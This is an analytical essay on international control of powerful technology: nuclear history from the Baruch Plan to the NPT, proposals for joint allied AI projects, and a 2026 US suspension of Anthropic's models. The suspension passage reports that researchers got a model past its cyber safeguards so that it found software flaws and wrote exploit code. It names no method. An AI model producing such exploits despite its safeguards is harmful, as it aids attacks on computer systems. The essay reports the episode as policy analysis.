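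The break hurt Britain more than the United States. Britain spent scarce money rediscovering what its own scientists had helped work out in America. In 1948 it also gave up its right to be asked before the United States used the bomb, in return for a limited exchange of information. The United States gained little, since its law did not stop Britain from becoming the third nuclear power. But the American fear of leaks was reasonable. Talks on a fuller partnership were under way in 1949 but collapsed after Klaus Fuchs, who had been on the British team at Los Alamos, confessed to spying.

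The United States and Britain resumed the exchange in July 1958. By then the Soviet Union had launched the first satellite and Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb. Congress allowed weapon designs to be shared only with allies that had already made "substantial progress" of their own. Britain qualified because it had ignored American wishes and built a bomb. It soon began making its own version of an American warhead.

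Britain and the United States never came close to fighting each other, and both joined NATO in 1949. Their quarrel was far milder than the one in the 1991 scenario of an arms race among allies, but both began when the leading country shut out an ally, which then developed the technology itself.

### Bohr's case for openness

Niels Bohr wanted Roosevelt and Churchill to make an offer to Stalin. He met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt that August. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), Bohr proposed that the United States tell the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb project and begin talks on international control, with a full exchange of scientific information and some guarantee of common security. He expected an arms race otherwise, but he did not explain how control would work.

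His case depended more on the timing of the offer than on its details. Stalin might take it as a sign of trust if it came while the three countries were still allies and nobody had used an atomic bomb, but he would probably take a later offer as a threat.

Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt thinking he had made an impression. But the Hyde Park memorandum, which promised Britain a lasting partnership, also rejected Bohr's idea and called for inquiries to make sure he was not leaking secrets to the Russians.

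Stalin already knew about the project from his spies, so telling him that it existed would have given away little. Keeping quiet did harm, because he knew that his allies were hiding it. At the Potsdam conference in July 1945, Truman told him only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual force. Nobody tested Bohr's proposal, and there is reason to doubt that it would have worked. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Stalin saw scientific exchange mainly as a way to extract American knowledge.

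### An authority that would own the dangerous work

Within two years a much more detailed plan had reached the top of the American government. Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, led the group that wrote it, and J. Robert Oppenheimer was the leading physicist among its consultants. The group finished the plan, known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, in March 1946.

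The consultants thought inspection alone would fail. Power stations and bombs need material from the same mines and many of the same plants, so inspectors would constantly have to guess what engineers intended. The report proposed an Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, that would own the world's uranium and carry out every dangerous activity itself. Countries could still do safe work, such as running power stations. A country with its own enrichment plant would be breaking the rules, whatever it said the plant was for.

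The authority would spread its plants among several countries. If the system collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil, no country would start far ahead. Wu reports that Acheson thought of the plan mainly as a "warning device", which would give other countries time to react. The report also relied on the mistaken assumption that the authority could treat reactor fuel so that nobody could use it in a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe say this is impossible.

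### Baruch's changes and Gromyko's reply

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch refused to be a mere "messenger boy" for the report. The original plan relied on openness and cooperation more than on immediate punishment, as Los Alamos National Laboratory explains, and Baruch wanted it to be tougher. The version he presented on 14 June 1946 made these main changes:

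- Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack.
- No member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator.
- Private companies could mine and refine uranium, which the report had reserved for the authority.

Baruch fought hardest over the veto. Acheson and the journalist Walter Lippmann thought this fight was pointless, because the only serious punishment for a great power was war, and a UN vote would not settle whether to fight one. But the veto mattered to the Soviet Union, which the United States and its allies could easily outvote.

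Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented a rival plan five days later. Under it, all countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy any they had within three months. Each government would punish violators under its own laws. A committee would work out how to make sure countries complied, and the veto would stay.

Neither side changed its position much in the next six months. At the end of December the commission approved a report based largely on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, so the vote did not settle the matter. The talks continued until November 1949, but they had lost most of their purpose after the Soviet Union tested its own bomb on 29 August.

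### Who gives up its advantage first?

The two governments disagreed about the order of the steps as well as the veto. According to Atomic Archive, the United States wanted working controls before it gave up any bombs, while the Soviet Union wanted a ban before serious negotiations. Either order would have left one side exposed if the process had stopped partway.

| | Baruch's plan | Gromyko's plan |
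|---|---|---|
| First step | All countries, including the Soviet Union, reveal their uranium resources | The United States destroys its bombs |
| Left until later | The United States gives up its bombs | Countries agree how to check the ban |
| If the plan collapses after the first step | The United States still has its bombs and knows more about where to aim them | The Soviet Union has the larger army and a bomb programme that nobody has inspected |

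Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, compared the American offer to a card game. The Soviet Union's only two cards, he said, were that the Americans did not know what uranium it had or how far its science had advanced. In his view, the United States was asking to see both cards before deciding whether to keep playing.

The Americans also had a reason for the order they wanted. They had sent most of their soldiers home, while the Soviet Union had kept a large army near Western Europe. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime science, argued that giving up the bomb in a single step would leave the Soviet Union in the stronger military position. American officials disagreed about the veto, but according to OSTI's *international control*, they never considered compromising on the stages.

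In theory, negotiators could divide such a process into many small, matching steps, so that neither side ever risks much. That was hard here because some steps could not be reversed. The United States could promise to stop making bombs and start again a month later, but once the Soviet Union had revealed where its mines were, it could not take that information back. Zaidi and Dafoe add that inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have seemed to Moscow like a threat to its survival. The United States also had a reason for secrecy, because it had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and did not want the Soviet Union to know.

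### The American monopoly

American leaders were in no hurry to compromise, partly because they expected their monopoly to last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union lacked both good uranium and the industry to use it. One American war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. Bush and the chemist James Conant had advised in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, which was much closer to the truth.

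Its monopoly on the atomic bomb gave the United States little power over Soviet behaviour. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, had hoped the monopoly would help him in negotiations, and he turned to international control in late 1945 after finding that it did not.

Some Americans wanted to use the bomb while only the United States had it. Generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay argued for using force to stop the Soviet programme, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, a well-known pacifist, called for the United States to threaten war. Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why the United States did not attack. The public was tired of war, and some officials thought a surprise attack contrary to American principles. The United States also had few bombs and did not know where many of the targets were, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe in response.

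The United States never had a decisive advantage over the Soviet Union, so its restraint in these years is weak evidence that a democracy would resist using one.

After the talks failed, the United States and the Soviet Union built the arsenals that Bohr had feared. Their combined stockpile grew from fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947, all of them American, to more than 10,000 by 1959.

### Would Stalin have accepted any terms?

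Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. American policymaking was muddled, and Truman came to regret appointing Baruch, but Zaidi and Dafoe doubt better organisation would have saved the plan. They think success would have needed very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945, equal military strength, or leaders who were far more afraid of an arms race.

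They are also impressed that the plan got as far as it did, since the only country with the bomb officially proposed to give it up to an international body. But much of the support was shallow. Some of Baruch's team would accept a deal only if the United States made no real concessions, and by the middle of 1946 the American and Soviet governments were negotiating largely for propaganda.

A simpler explanation is that Stalin would have refused any terms, so American mistakes hardly mattered. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) argues that he was close to having his own bomb and would not accept a plan that limited Soviet sovereignty. This overstates how close he was, since he was still three years away, but he had ordered a crash programme in August 1945. Soviet physicists started their first reactor on 25 December 1946, days before the vote.

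Documents from Stalin's archive give this view some support. In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, warned that his side seemed to oppose any kind of checking. The next month Stalin approved a new proposal for inspection bodies under the Security Council. The historian David Holloway, who discusses the documents in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, thinks Stalin made this apparent concession mainly to look reasonable and deny the Americans any political gain from their monopoly. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

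Zaidi and Dafoe largely agree about Stalin but give more weight to American reluctance. Gromyko partly supported them when he added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his weapons either. All this makes Soviet acceptance in 1946 very unlikely, but it is weaker evidence about 1944, when Bohr wanted to approach Stalin before the bomb existed.

### What smaller agreements achieved

Later agreements required much less of governments. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully and checks that they do not divert material to weapons. Governments keep their own reactors and declare what they have. Inspectors compare these declarations with the material and use seals and cameras to monitor it between visits. This is close to the system the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants had thought inadequate.

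In the 1980s Iraq ran a large secret programme to enrich uranium while inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly visited the sites Iraq had declared. The agency learned the extent of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. Since 1997 countries have been able to sign an additional protocol that gives inspectors more information and wider access.

The agency did better in North Korea. Its inspectors' tests there in 1992 showed that the government had probably made more plutonium than it admitted, but they could only report this. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006.

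Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, came closer to the idea of common ownership. France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed its treaty in 1957, 12 years after Germany had occupied most of the others. Euratom legally owns the enriched uranium and plutonium in its members' civilian industries, although companies hold and use them. Its inspectors can visit civilian plants. The treaty did not cover military work, and France tested a bomb in 1960. None of the other five founders built one. They also had American protection through NATO, so Euratom does not fully explain their restraint, but it let West Germany build a large nuclear industry that its neighbours could monitor.

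The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to get them and accepted IAEA inspections. In return, they could have civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate disarmament in good faith. About 190 countries have joined, but India, Israel and Pakistan never have.

In March 1963, when there were four nuclear powers, President Kennedy said he feared there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. The actual figures below include Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, and India from its first test in 1974.

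| Year | Kennedy's fear | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 10 | 6 |
| 1975 | 15–20 | 7 |
| 2026 | No forecast | 9 |

In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 11 to 16 more countries might acquire nuclear weapons within 12 years, but only three did. South Africa later built six bombs, then dismantled them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency check its account of the program.

The treaty is only part of the reason that more countries did not build nuclear weapons. Kennedy wanted a ban on nuclear tests, so he had reason to stress the danger of their spread. Many countries that could have built a bomb never seriously tried. The United States protected its allies so they would not need one, and in the 1970s it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop work that might have led to one. The treaty probably made this pressure more effective, because a government that had promised not to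 build a bomb could not easily defend a secret programme.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty avoided the problem that had defeated the Baruch and Gromyko plans by asking countries without nuclear weapons to forgo them before the nuclear powers disarmed. They accepted because they gained reactors, some assurance that their neighbours would not build bombs and, in many cases, an ally's protection. More than half a century later, all five recognised powers still have nuclear weapons. Two rivals that are both close to a breakthrough would find such a bargain much harder to accept, since neither would agree to go without the technology while the other kept it.

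### How far the comparison with AI goes

The comparison is strongest for hardware. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that training the most capable models takes huge, expensive and visible data centres. Many steps in making their chips depend on one to three companies. By contrast, the main group of nuclear exporters controls items with both civilian and military uses, each of which has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield expects that international rules could concentrate on five to ten AI companies. Better algorithms could undo this advantage, along with other controls that rely on chips.

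Nuclear technology in 1946 and AI today differ in an important way, which is who owns them. The American government owned its bombs and the plants that made them, so it could offer them to an international authority. Companies own most frontier AI, and a government would have to bind them by law before it could promise much to a rival. Some writers want to put advanced AI research under an international monopoly modelled on the Acheson–Lilienthal plan. Rendall and colleagues warn that such a monopoly would face some of the same obstacles as the original plan.

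AI also has far more civilian value than atomic power had in 1946. No business ran on atomic power then, so giving up national control of it would have disrupted very little. Companies and governments already use AI for everyday work, and an army could use many of the same models and chips.

Zaidi and Dafoe add that extra nuclear weapons become much less useful once a country has enough to survive an attack and strike back. Rivals can then accept rough equality without feeling helpless. Nobody has identified a similar threshold for AI, so a country might always fear that a rival's slightly better system would matter.

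Software is also much easier to copy than a bomb, and a developer that hands over a model's weights can keep a copy on a few hard drives. Gromyko's three-month deadline for destroying weapons would mean little for AI, because nobody could show that every copy had been deleted. An agreement would have to rely more on controlling the chips and data centres needed to train models and run them on a large scale.

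## What could keep competition among allied democracies friendly?

Unlike rivals, allies do not expect to fight each other, but they still have to settle who gets a new technology when one of them pulls ahead. The United States and Britain handled this badly with the atomic bomb.

The last scenario in Chapter 13 of *Unbounding the Future* describes allies who handle competition better. Japan, Europe and the United States still quarrel over trade, but their economies remain closely linked and Japan wants more joint research. The three also keep up their military cooperation, partly to offset the quarrels. When the first assemblers appear, it hardly matters who built them, because laboratories publish their results and compete to impress one another.

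Armies in this scenario also set up classified programmes, but these fall behind because scientists who cannot talk freely learn more slowly. Joint projects also let each country see what the others are doing, which the book calls "mutual inspection". Together the democracies hold a decisive lead. They trade freely with one another and tighten their Cold War export rules so that dictators cannot buy critical technology.

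In this scenario, unlike the book's arms race scenario, foreign scientists work in the laboratories and the alliance continues after the Soviet threat has gone. Countries that still rely on each other for defence have little to gain by preparing to strike each other. Trade disputes occur in both scenarios, so they cannot explain why one ends well and the other badly.

The scenario also depends on open research advancing faster than secret research. That was a reasonable assumption for chemistry in 1991, but in frontier AI, secret research is ahead. The leading American companies publish little about how they train their best models, and developers who release their weights are some months behind. Most of America's allies have no frontier developer at all, so they have to negotiate for access to information about the leading programmes that ordinary scientific publication will not give them.

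The book claims, less persuasively, that officials who take the technology most seriously will be the most eager to cooperate, because they expect it to end the scarcities that countries fight over. But in the book's own arms race scenario, military planners also study the technology closely, and what they learn frightens them.

### Three older partnerships

People who propose joint AI projects often model them on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory; Intelsat, which built the first global system of communications satellites; or the International Space Station.

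| | CERN | Intelsat, on its 1964 terms | Space Station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 12 European countries in 1954, about 25 now | The US, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia, with others joining later | The US, Russia, Japan, Canada and 11 European countries |
| Money | Each country pays according to its national income | Members invest capital, pay for the service and share the returns | Each partner builds and runs its own parts, and barters for the rest |
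| Votes | One per country | In proportion to use, with 60.1% for the US at first | Consensus, but NASA can settle most matters if talks fail |
| Results | CERN publishes them | Members get satellite service and free access to inventions and technical data | Partners get laboratory space and crew time according to what they provide |

CERN has lasted because its members need it and have little reason to hide anything from each other. Particle accelerators grew too expensive for universities, and then for small countries, to build alone. CERN's founding treaty also rules out military work, so members can share results without giving away weapons. Politics can still limit cooperation, as it did in 2024, when CERN ended its cooperation with Russia because of the war in Ukraine.

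The Space Station kept Russia and the United States working together through the same war. Russian engines provide much of the thrust that keeps the station in orbit, and American solar panels supply much of its electricity, so neither country could easily run it alone. China never joined, and in 2011 Congress barred NASA from working directly with China without special approval. Ten years later, Chinese astronauts moved into China's own station.

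The Intelsat case is the most useful for AI, because the United States was so far ahead that it could have acted alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains why it did not. The Kennedy administration wanted a quick victory in the space race and influence in developing countries, and feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a private monopoly serving only rich countries. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but did not have the technology, so they negotiated for the best terms they could get.

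Washington got favourable terms quickly by promising to renegotiate them later. Intelsat's satellites covered every inhabited continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Under the new terms, which took effect in 1973, the American vote could not exceed 40%, however much the United States used the system. COMSAT, the American company that had managed the whole system, had to hand over control by 1979. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly for more than a decade, then lost business to regional satellites and undersea cables. Its members privatised it in 2001, after the end of the Cold War had removed most of the American motive for the organisation.

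This is a good record for a partnership between unequal allies. But Intelsat never faced the hardest problem, which is sharing civilian technology without sharing a military advantage, because armed forces set up separate satellite systems. AI developers cannot separate civilian and military uses as neatly.

### Three plans for AI

A "CERN for AI" would pool public money to build computing centres that no university and few countries could afford. Belfield notes that people use the phrase for several aims, including general AI research, safety research and the training of frontier models. In 2025 the president of the European Commission compared a €20 billion plan for very large European computing centres to CERN.

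America's allies have a stronger financial reason than the United States to build a joint AI laboratory like CERN, because American companies have so far found the money themselves. CERN's practice of publishing everything is a bigger obstacle, since a laboratory that published a frontier model's weights would give them to every government and criminal group at once. CERN's approach therefore suits safety research better than building frontier models, because a country loses little when others copy its safeguards.

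The second plan, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), tentatively proposes an "Intelsat for AGI". The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to chip production. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI and ban all other frontier training on their territory. Other countries that agreed to stop frontier training would get cheap but restricted access, a share of the equity and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose AI-related trade.

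The plan also includes technical measures to stop the United States from taking everything for itself. Half the data centres would be outside America, and the leaders of every founding country would have a switch that could shut them all down. If the technology allowed it, the project would encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that two-thirds would have to agree before anyone could use the weights.

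Belfield's plan gives the allies less. His US-led partnership would include governments in Europe, East Asia, Canada and Australia, and companies such as Nvidia, ASML, TSMC and the main AI developers. They would start by training one frontier model as a pilot, build larger computing clusters if that went well, and later bring in the remaining private and national projects. Member countries would use the models over the internet, or licensed bodies in each country would receive the weights under guard, much as power stations receive reactor fuel from a central enrichment plant.

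Belfield expects the United States to consult its allies but give them no vote, because it would not risk being outvoted on something so important. Allies could complain, or leave and take their money and chip-making equipment with them. He thinks this would still restrain the United States, since it would have to keep most of its partners more or less satisfied.

He considers CERN and the Space Station poor models because they are mainly scientific and have included adversaries. He prefers the F-35 fighter programme, in which the United States leads, one American company is the main contractor, and allies that contribute more get more technology and earlier access. That programme is notorious for delays and rising costs. The United States also expelled one partner, Turkey, in 2019 for buying a Russian air defence system, although Turkish companies made parts for the aircraft and Turkey had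 paid about $1.4 billion.

Belfield ranks his proposed partnership, a private project and a purely American government project on seven qualities. The partnership comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security, and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, and feasibility may matter more than the other six qualities combined.

### How much power would the leader have?

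Under majority voting, a country with more than half the votes can do whatever it likes. A higher threshold can leave it able to stop decisions but unable to make them alone. Let *s* be the leader's share of the votes and *t* the share that a decision needs. The leader can block a decision if the other members together fall short of *t*, and it cannot pass one alone if its own share does. Both are true when

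1 − *t* < *s* < *t*.

If decisions need two-thirds of the votes, a leader with between one-third and two-thirds can block any decision but can't pass one alone. With 40%, for example, the leader would need more than 26 percentage points from others to pass anything.

Intelsat's 1964 terms guaranteed the United States at least 50.5% of the votes, so nothing could pass without it. But 14 kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percentage points. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 points between them, so the United States also needed some European support. If a dispute about matters such as budgets, contracts or launches lasted 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 points, which those three countries could supply, so Europe could delay such decisions but not block them. In practice, Intelsat's members made most decisions unanimously.

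In Forethought's AI plan, the United States would have 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Countries in good standing would get 10%, and other investors could buy the remaining 23%. The United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give a model or whether to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six of the nine founders.

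Suppose the eight allies hold equal stakes of about 1.9% each, and all the equity carries votes. The United States and five allies would have about 61%, so they would need a little over 5 percentage points from other shareholders. If all eight allies agreed, the founders would have 67% and could pass the decision without other shareholders' votes. Any four allies could block it by refusing, even though they owned only 7.5% of the project.

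The requirement for six founders is more important than the two-thirds vote. Under the plan, companies can buy equity but cannot vote. If companies bought the whole 23%, and only the remaining shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%. It would pass the two-thirds test by itself, so only the need for five other founders to agree would restrain it.

### What allies have set up so far

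Nothing like these plans exists. The closest thing to shared inspection is a network of government institutes that test AI models. Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States launched it in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Its members develop testing methods and have run joint tests, but membership doesn't give a country the right to see or use another country's best model.

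The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, says that 24 governments have joined its declaration on making AI supply chains more secure. The signatories include Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which are not democracies. The group could help members get chips and minerals in a crisis, but it gives them no vote over American AI policy.

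In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei develops his entente strategy into a more ambitious coalition. Its members would share chips and chip-making machines freely with one another. They would coordinate safety rules, defend each other against AI attacks, help each other cope with job losses, and speed up the spread of benefits such as new medicines. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression at home. He hopes that less democratic countries would accept these standards to join.

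Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. That makes the coalition easier to join, but it also lets the leading country change its mind about sharing, as the United States did that same month.

### The suspension of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected organisations could use it to defend computer systems.

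Three days later, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company received an order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those it employed. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone but kept its older models available.

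Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the sequence that followed:

- On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again.
- On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, after 18 days.
- On 1 July Fable 5 returned worldwide, 19 days after the order.

Foreign partners in the Mythos programme were still waiting for access when the controls ended.

The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. It trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the danger minor. But even if the danger was serious, the order was a blunt response,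 because it treated a British hospital and a Chinese spy agency alike.

The most telling case was Britain, whose AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release. After the order, Britain asked for an exemption and Washington refused, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). Decades of intelligence sharing and a place in the testing network did not restore British users' access.

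Other allies reacted quickly. By 15 June the European Commission had said the controls "should not be discriminatory", as Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026) reports. At the G7 summit in France that week, President Emmanuel Macron warned that his country would not buy models that somebody could switch off overnight. He also discussed giving "trusted partners" access, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). Indian prime minister Narendra Modi asked for broad access to American models.

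The anger crossed party lines. *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) lists the French centrist Gabriel Attal and two far-right politicians, Jordan Bardella and Geert Wilders of the Netherlands, among those calling for Europe to control its own AI.

Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. The administration's feud with Anthropic, which had begun over military uses of Claude, may therefore not fully explain the restrictions on Anthropic's models. Allies had reason to think that buying from a different American company would not protect them.

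Kerry was acting secretary of commerce in 2013, when Snowden's leaks about American surveillance began. He remembers President Obama alarming people in other countries by assuring Americans that one surveillance programme did not apply to US citizens. The administration later made its surveillance more transparent and added safeguards, but European judges have since struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States. Kerry expects the suspension to do similar damage, because it "brands allies as adversaries, moving them to do the same".

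The first steps look like the 1991 arms race scenario, in which excluded allies paid for their own projects. By Kerry's count, 46 countries were already publicly funding about 135 national AI projects in 2026. But no ally seems to have responded to the suspension by preparing for conflict with the United States. European politicians talked about data centres and suppliers, which is still friendly competition, though less friendly than before.

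A vote alone would not have prevented the suspension. Under Forethought's plan, withdrawing a model would probably count as a major decision and need the agreement of six founders. But an American president could still order companies on American soil to disobey the project, and they would face American courts if they refused. The allies would need working data centres and a usable copy of the model outside the United States. The plan provides the data centres, but it divides the encrypted weights so that six founders would have to cooperate to use them. In an emergency, requiring six founders to agree to a withdrawal might also keep a dangerous model in use while nine governments argued about it. Founders could reduce that risk by letting any one of them stop a model for a few days and requiring a vote to keep it off for longer.

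### Would a joint project make things worse?

A joint project could speed up the race it is meant to calm. Forethought's plan would pay for training runs three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, and Forethought concedes that AGI would probably arrive sooner as a result. The argument for accepting this is that a project with no close competitor could pause when it needed to, even if only for a few months at a time. The tradeoff makes sense if members use the lead for caution and close their separate projects, since keeping those projects going would enlarge the race without gaining any extra time.

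China might also see such a project as a hostile bloc. Belfield replies that a joint project should worry Beijing less than an American one, because the United States could hardly plan a surprise attack without its allies or companies noticing. That is a sensible point about secret attacks, but China would also worry about open pressure, such as a coalition denying it chips and trade. Forethought would invite China to join, though not as a founder, and would leave Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely. Leaving Taiwan out at the start has a drawback, since it makes most of the chips the project would need.

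Excluding a rival does not necessarily hold it back. The Soviet Union responded to Intelsat with Intersputnik, which stayed small, but China built a successful space station after the United States shut it out. Chinese AI developers are only months behind, so their situation looks more like that of China's space program.

The remaining objection is that allies would become still more dependent on the United States. Europe controls less than 5% of the world's AI infrastructure, compared with 75% for the United States and 15% for China, according to an estimate by Clemens Fuest, head of Germany's ifo Institute, cited by DW. If European countries closed their own projects to join an American one and Washington then cut them off, they would be worse off than if they had never joined.

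Belfield answers that allies have their own bargaining power because the United States needs Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories, and Japanese and Korean suppliers. They could threaten to combine these with British and Canadian researchers and cheap electricity from France, Canada and Scandinavia in a joint project without the Americans. He doubts that they would carry out the threat, since Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American protection against China. Still, a threat need not be very credible if the allies ask for little, such as a guaranteed notice period before any cutoff, which would constrain Washington far less than a veto.

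Forethought suggests that the smaller democracies agree on their terms with each other before approaching Washington. In June 2026 Britain asked for an exemption for itself, and a country asking alone is easier to refuse.

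## What can the leader do to reassure its rivals?

An ally that loses access to a technology can complain or look for another supplier. A rival has more to fear, because the leader might use the technology to overpower it. Drexler's plan is for the leader to calm that fear without giving up its lead.

### Why promises are hard to believe

A leading country can promise never to attack its rivals and mean it. But once it has a decisive advantage, it could break the promise with little risk to itself, and its rivals could not stop it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. James Fearon showed in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that it can cause war even between governments that know all the facts and would both be better off with a deal.

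In a simplified version of the argument, everything two countries might fight over, now and in the future, is worth 1, and the years before the breakthrough account for 0.1 of that. If the weaker country attacks today, it has a 50% chance of winning and loses 0.2 in the war either way, so it can expect 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. If it waits, it can get at most 0.1, because the leader might give way on everything until the breakthrough but can take whatever it likes afterwards. The weaker country therefore does better by attacking, however generous the leader is today.

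It would wait if it could count on a large enough share of the future. Let *g* be the share it keeps after the breakthrough. Waiting is better when

0.1 + 0.9*g* > 0.3, which means *g* must be more than about 0.22.

Guaranteeing the weaker country less than a quarter of the future would be enough to keep the peace. If the leader promises half, the weaker country must believe there is at least a 44% chance that the leader will keep its word. The weaker country also has less reason to attack when war would be more damaging. If it would lose 0.45 by fighting, as it easily could in a nuclear war, attacking is worth only 0.05, and it does better to wait even without a promise.

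Democracies have a particular difficulty reassuring rivals because their leaders change. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which strictly limited defences against long-range missiles. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave six months' notice, as the treaty allowed, and the United States left. Drexler wanted institutions whose aims a new government could not easily change, which would require something stronger than a ratified treaty.

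### Defences that cannot attack

A leader that built only defences would need to make fewer promises, because it would have nothing to attack with. Jervis argued in 1978 that the success of this approach depends on whether other countries can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, and whether attacking is easier than defending.

| | Attacking is easier | Defending is easier |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive weapons look alike | The most dangerous case: even peaceful countries must prepare to attack | Countries alarm each other, but each can be safe without matching every rival |
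| Offensive and defensive weapons look different | Peaceful countries can recognise each other, but an aggressor is still a serious threat | The safest case |

When offensive and defensive weapons look different, a peaceful country can reassure its rivals by buying only defensive ones, and a country that buys offensive ones gives its rivals a warning. But whether a weapon is defensive often depends on how an army uses it. Jervis pointed out that anti-aircraft missiles seem purely defensive, since they can't be used until enemy planes arrive. But in 1973, Egypt used them to protect the troops it sent across the Suez Canal to attack Israeli forces.

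Drexler's active shields belong in the safest case. He compared them to white blood cells, which patrol the body and destroy invaders. Tiny machines would do the same to dangerous replicators, after engineers had tested them in sealed laboratories against every threat they could invent. He also gave the example of defences in space, which are closer to ordinary military technology and where the atmosphere can help to separate defence from attack. An interceptor light enough to burn up on the way down could hit a weapon in orbit but not a city, and air quickly stops some kinds of particle beam.

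Ordinary missile defence did not qualify, because a country can combine it with missiles of its own, and it then helps far more in striking first than in surviving a first strike. Suppose two countries have 1,000 warheads each, and one has a defence that stops 90% of incoming warheads. If its enemy fires first, 100 warheads get through and destroy the country anyway. But if the defended country fires first and destroys 900 of its enemy's warheads on the ground, the enemy can fire back only 100, and the defence stops all but 10.

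President Reagan acknowledged this problem in the speech of March 1983 that launched his missile defence programme. His solution was to share the finished system with the Soviet Union. Walter Mondale, his opponent in the 1984 election, said in a televised debate that he would not hand over such advanced technology, so Soviet leaders could see that the offer might not outlast Reagan's presidency. When Reagan repeated the offer to Mikhail Gorbachev at Reykjavik in October 1986, Gorbachev said he could not take it seriously because the United States would not even share milking machines. The meeting ended without an agreement because Reagan refused to confine work on the system to laboratories.

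Even if the offer to share was sincere, the Soviet Union would have had to trust a shield designed by its enemy, which might have known of a flaw or built one in.

Gorbachev later gave more convincing reassurance. In December 1988 he told the United Nations that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 people and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. The withdrawal would include units trained to cross rivers under fire, which an army needs much more for invasion than for defence. Western governments could watch the units leave, and a leader planning to attack would have been foolish to withdraw them.

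AI developers would find it hard to share a model that finds software flaws, because it can help a spy as well as an engineer. Fixes for those flaws are much safer to share. When Firefox's developers used Claude Mythos Preview to repair their browser, Chinese users could download the repairs too, and a repaired browser can't be used to attack a country. A leader could do this on a larger scale by quickly repairing software that its rivals also use. This would protect the rivals from many attacks, but it would not show that the leader had given up the model or reported every flaw the model found.

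Active shields would also need access to everywhere a threat might appear. A shield that destroyed dangerous machines inside China without China's permission would look like an occupying force, even if it never harmed anyone. Such a shield would conflict with Drexler's condition that democracies leave other governments in control of their own territory.

### Making cooperation the better choice

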